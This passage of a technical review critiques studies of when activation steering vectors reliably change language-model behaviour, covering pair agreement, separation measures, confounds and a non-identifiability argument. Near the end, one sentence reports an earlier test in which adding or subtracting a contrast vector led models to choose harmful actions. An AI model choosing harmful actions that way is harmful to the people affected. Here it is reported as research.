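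"The wrong way" includes tiny shifts that wouldn't change the answer, and a vector with no consistent effect would score about 50%. So the worst datasets are better described as unsteerable than as steerable in reverse. But even in the six most steerable datasets, where the average shift multiplied the odds of the desired answer by between 8 and 23, roughly 10 to 23% of the questions moved the wrong way. (Both ranges cover several ways of writing the prompts.)

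### Do the pairs agree with their average?

Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in activations for pair $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Braun measured how well the pairs agree by taking the mean cosine between each difference and the average:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i,v).$$

Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant. In the least steerable datasets, many of the differences were close to perpendicular to the vector built from them.

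Difference vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average, while in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, agreement would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

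Steering also tended to work better when the positive and negative activations were well separated. Braun measured how far each activation lay along the steering vector, then divided the gap between the positive and negative averages by the spread within each class. The classes didn't overlap in the most steerable datasets and overlapped a lot in the least steerable ones.

He also trained linear classifiers, which separated the classes with little or no overlap, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction was available, because each classifier had only 1,000 training activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training data, even with random labels.

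Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, put numbers on both predictors in September, using six newer models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where the denominator is the total variance of the activations within the positive and negative classes. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement among pairs did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. With all the models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was practically unchanged after they controlled for the dataset or the layer.

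Some of this correlation may reflect the vectors' lengths. Both studies use the average difference as the steering vector without rescaling it, so pairs that disagree produce a shorter vector, which has less effect at a given strength. Length is a much poorer explanation for why some questions move the wrong way, because doubling a vector roughly doubles its effect on every question without changing the sign. Braun's correlation with the share of questions that move the wrong way is therefore better evidence that agreement between pairs matters.

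### Why disagreement suggests more than one direction

Braun's explanation is that adding a constant vector is too simple an operation for some behaviours. A small example shows how, as a result, steering could move the answers to some questions the wrong way.

Suppose a dataset mixes two kinds of question. For 80% of them, the behaviour corresponds to direction $a$, and for the other 20% it corresponds to direction $b$, which is 120 degrees from $a$. The average difference is $v=0.8\,a+0.2\,b$. Its dot product is $0.8-0.1=0.7$ with $a$ and $-0.4+0.2=-0.2$ with $b$. If the model responds to $a$ on the first kind of question and to $b$ on the second, then steering with $v$ strengthens the behaviour on 80% of the questions and weakens it on the rest. More data from the same mixture would make the estimate of $v$ more precise but wouldn't fix the effect on the other 20%.

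Low agreement also has a less troubling possible explanation. Every pair might share one concept direction and add something specific to its own wording, so the average would be right even if no single pair came close to it. Reproducibility can't distinguish the two explanations, because the average stabilizes with enough pairs in both cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper from the same project, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with each other.

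Steering moves some questions the wrong way, which favours the first explanation, a mixture of directions. If the pairs disagreed only because of noise, averaging 250 of them should give a vector that moves nearly every question the right way, unless the model responds differently to the same direction on different questions. Computing $\Delta_i$ for the test questions could check this. If a mixture of directions is responsible, the questions that steering moves the wrong way should be those whose own differences point away from $v$.

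Low agreement is a reason to doubt that any single direction fits the behaviour as the dataset defines it. The dataset could be at fault. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may represent some of the unsteerable behaviours as several separate behaviours.

### High agreement can come from a confound

High agreement between pairs is less informative. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with different combinations of an answer letter at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. When he used an instruction without an answer letter, the pairs agreed so well that vectors from ten of them usually had cosine similarities above 0.95 with the vector from the full dataset. But vectors from these prompts didn't steer any better than the others.

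A likely reason is that every positive prompt contained the same instruction and every negative prompt contained its opposite. Any difference between those two instructions appears in every pair, whether it concerns the behaviour or just the wording. High agreement therefore shows that the pairs have something in common, but not that it is the concept.

A simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai appears to contradict this, but it included noise and no confounds. They constructed artificial activations from a known concept direction and many other features, computed the difference-in-means vector, and measured how close it came to the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio and the agreement among pairs both tracked this closeness, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90. The other features were random in the same way on both sides, so only the target concept differed systematically.

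A confound can raise the signal-to-noise ratio. In the earlier example with harmlessness, politeness and refusal, the unbalanced prompts gave a vector with a squared length of 7.25, compared with 5 after balancing for politeness. If the variance within each class is the same in both cases, the unbalanced vector's signal-to-noise ratio is 45% higher. Choosing a dataset by this ratio would therefore favor the unbalanced prompts, even though their vector has a cosine of only 0.74 with harmlessness, compared with 0.89 for the balanced prompts.

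The seven kinds of prompt also give some evidence on uniqueness. For the same behaviours, vectors from different kinds of prompt had average cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. All seven kinds moved answers in the intended direction on average, none was clearly best, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. However, their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects but move the answers to particular questions in opposite directions.

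### Adding something that the output ignores

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can single out one steering vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian, $J$, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output logit changes as each entry of the activation changes. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, steering with $v$ changes the logits by approximately $\alpha Jv$. Now take any vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0=0$. Then

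$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same first-order effect on the output. The set of all such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$. If it contains anything besides zero, it contains infinitely many vectors, and they give infinitely many different steering vectors with the same effect.

For example, if an activation had only three entries and later layers did not use the third, then $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,5)$ would steer the model identically, so no behavioural test could show which of them was "the" concept vector.

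The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove equivalence as the paper defines it. Under that definition, two vectors are equivalent only if they produce the same output on every prompt and at every strength. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a vector in its null space for one prompt may not be in its null space for another. The proof works only if a single $v_0$ is in the null space for every prompt.

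The last layer of a model such as Llama shows how null spaces can differ between prompts. Before computing logits, the model rescales the final activation $h$ to a standard length, so making $h$ longer doesn't change the output. Therefore, $h$ is in the null space for that prompt. But adding the same $h$ to another prompt's final activation will generally change the logits.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in an appendix that the null spaces overlap because all prompts affect the same limited part of the output, but they don't measure the overlap.

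Even for one prompt, the Jacobian might not have an exact null space. It has a row for each token in the vocabulary (at least tens of thousands) and a column for each dimension of the activation (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). A matrix with more rows than columns can have a null space that contains only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that this is possible in theory, but argue that the *effective* rank is much lower. Effective rank ignores directions with a small effect, so a low effective rank doesn't show that any direction has exactly zero effect.

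They also estimated the effective rank without the Jacobian, by collecting activations from 200 prompts and counting the directions along which these varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 such directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But how much activations vary along a direction doesn't show how strongly later layers respond to it, so a model could be extremely sensitive to a direction along which activations rarely vary in ordinary text.

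The sample size also limits the count. If they recorded one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look empty whatever the model was like. (The paper puts the empty share at about 94% for Llama and 86 to 88% for Qwen. Its own ranks and dimensions give over 98% and 93 to 94%. The published figures are what one gets by dividing the ranks by 1,000.)

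### A version of the argument that works

Fixing a steering vector's effect on one score leaves almost every dimension free, and fixing its effect on the few scores that researchers usually compare still leaves most dimensions free. Suppose they score five traits on 100 prompts, which gives 500 numbers, and treat each score as an average over possible answers so that it changes smoothly. To first order, a steering vector changes these numbers through a matrix with 500 rows and 4,096 columns. The null space of that matrix, where changes to the vector don't affect the scores to first order, has at least $4{,}096-500=3{,}596$ dimensions.

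Infinitely many steering vectors are therefore equivalent on this test. This conclusion requires no assumption about effective rank, but it applies only to small steering strengths and those 100 prompts. With 820 prompts, there would be more scores than dimensions, so equivalent vectors would no longer be guaranteed, although many directions might still have effects too small to detect.

### Perpendicular vectors of unknown relative length

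Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they built a difference-in-means vector $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts and drew a random vector $v_\perp$ of length 1, perpendicular to $v$. They steered Llama and Qwen with $v$ and with $v+v_\perp$ on 100 new prompts, and used existing classifiers to score the answers for the trait.

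They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s}.$$

The researchers counted any $d$ below 0.2, conventionally a small effect, as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. If the answers were independent, two groups of 100 would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, so the test found hardly any difference.

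The paper never gives the length of $v$, which makes the result hard to interpret. If $v$ also has length 1, then $v+v_\perp$ is 45 degrees away from $v$, and the result is impressive. If $v$ has length 10, the two are less than 6 degrees apart, and similar scores are unsurprising. The paper repeats the test at strengths up to 3, but this scales both parts of the vector equally, so the angle doesn't change.

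An appendix reports an experiment with perpendicular vectors of the same length as $v$, but it measures logits instead of traits. Its table shows how far the next-token logits moved when the researchers steered with $v$, and how much further they moved when the researchers then added the perpendicular vector.

| Trait | Qwen: steering with $v$ | Qwen: adding $v_\perp$ | Llama: steering with $v$ | Llama: adding $v_\perp$ |
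|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved the logits 54 to 105% as far as steering did. The two steering vectors are therefore not equivalent under the paper's definition, which requires identical outputs. They might still affect the trait equally, since a random change to the logits needn't make an answer more or less formal. Adding the same amount to every token's logit would also increase these distances without changing any probability.

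Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data as support for equivalence. They divide the effect of adding $v_\perp$ to $v$ by the effect of *replacing* $v$ with a random vector of the same length. The ratios are 0.47 to 0.73, and they conclude that perpendicular vectors are less disruptive than random ones. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so the two kinds of vector are practically the same. The difference is that adding $v_\perp$ moves the activation by one length of $v$, while replacing $v$ moves it by about $\sqrt2$ lengths. A model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, and Qwen's ratios are all between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are mostly lower because replacing $v$ also removes the effect of $v$, and Llama is more sensitive to $v$ than to random directions.

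Other results in the paper are less favourable to equivalence. With 50 random directions per trait, the mean $d$ exceeded the threshold of 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, reaching 0.291 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test of whether the result held across different sets of prompts, $d$ was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' high variance on those traits. But $d$ is the difference between averages divided by the spread of the scores, so higher variance alone would make it smaller.

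### Nearly opposite vectors with similar scores

For each trait and model, they extracted one vector as the usual difference in means and another as the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from $-0.54$ to 0.32, yet the trait scores were similar, with the largest $d$ at 0.252. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed 123 degrees apart and $d$ was 0.191.

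Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as direct evidence that many different directions produce the same behaviour. Similar scores are good evidence for that only if both vectors substantially changed the sentiment of the answers, because two vectors that do almost nothing also produce similar scores. The paper plots scores at zero strength for the perpendicular test but gives no numbers for them, and its comparison of extraction methods includes no scores from the unsteered model. The appendix shows that the difference-in-means vectors changed the logits, but not how far any vector moved a trait.

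The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because either end of its axis can be called positive, which adds to the doubt. If the researchers had chosen the other end for sentiment, the cosine would have been 0.54, and the vector might have had a different effect. When two nearly opposite vectors appear to do the same thing, both ends of the axis may be equally ineffective or equally disruptive. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes such disruption in an earlier test, where adding a contrast vector and subtracting it both led models to choose harmful actions.

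A few additions would make the experiment much more convincing. The perpendicular vectors should be as long as $v$ in the trait test too. Including the unsteered scores would show whether $v$ had any effect to preserve. Steering with $-v$ would check the classifiers, because if they can't distinguish $v$ from its opposite, their failure to distinguish $v$ from $v+v_\perp$ means very little. And since Braun's vectors had similar average effects but different effects on individual questions, the comparison should be made prompt by prompt.

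### What behaviour can't identify

The conclusion that behaviour alone doesn't identify a direction still holds despite these criticisms. Many vectors can fit a finite set of tests, because there are fewer scores than dimensions. Other experiments also provide better evidence than the five traits do. Wollschläger and colleagues found perpendicular vectors that each controlled refusal, and Cheng and colleagues made three refusal vectors that all steered well despite low cosines with one another.

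Many steering vectors can work equally well even if the model has only one direction for a concept. Suppose later layers use only one direction $c$ to set how formal the output is, and a perpendicular direction $w$ has no effect on them. Steering with $c$, $c+w$, $c-5w$ or $c$ plus any other multiple of $w$ would then have the same effect on formality.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recommend adding structural constraints, such as sparsity or independence between concepts, which could narrow the choice. In this example, choosing the shortest vector with a given effect would pick out $c$. But in a real model, the shortest vector might differ from prompt to prompt, and it might raise the score through some quirk without representing the concept.

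Removal can also distinguish vectors that addition can't. Suppose $c$ and $w$ have length 1, and an activation contains one unit of $c$ and none of $w$. Removing its component along $c$ eliminates the formality signal, but removing its component along $c+w$ eliminates only half of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath extend their conclusion to every method that intervenes on a model and checks only its output, but their proof covers only adding a fixed vector. In this example, a removal experiment would tell $c$ from $c+w$ using the model's output alone.
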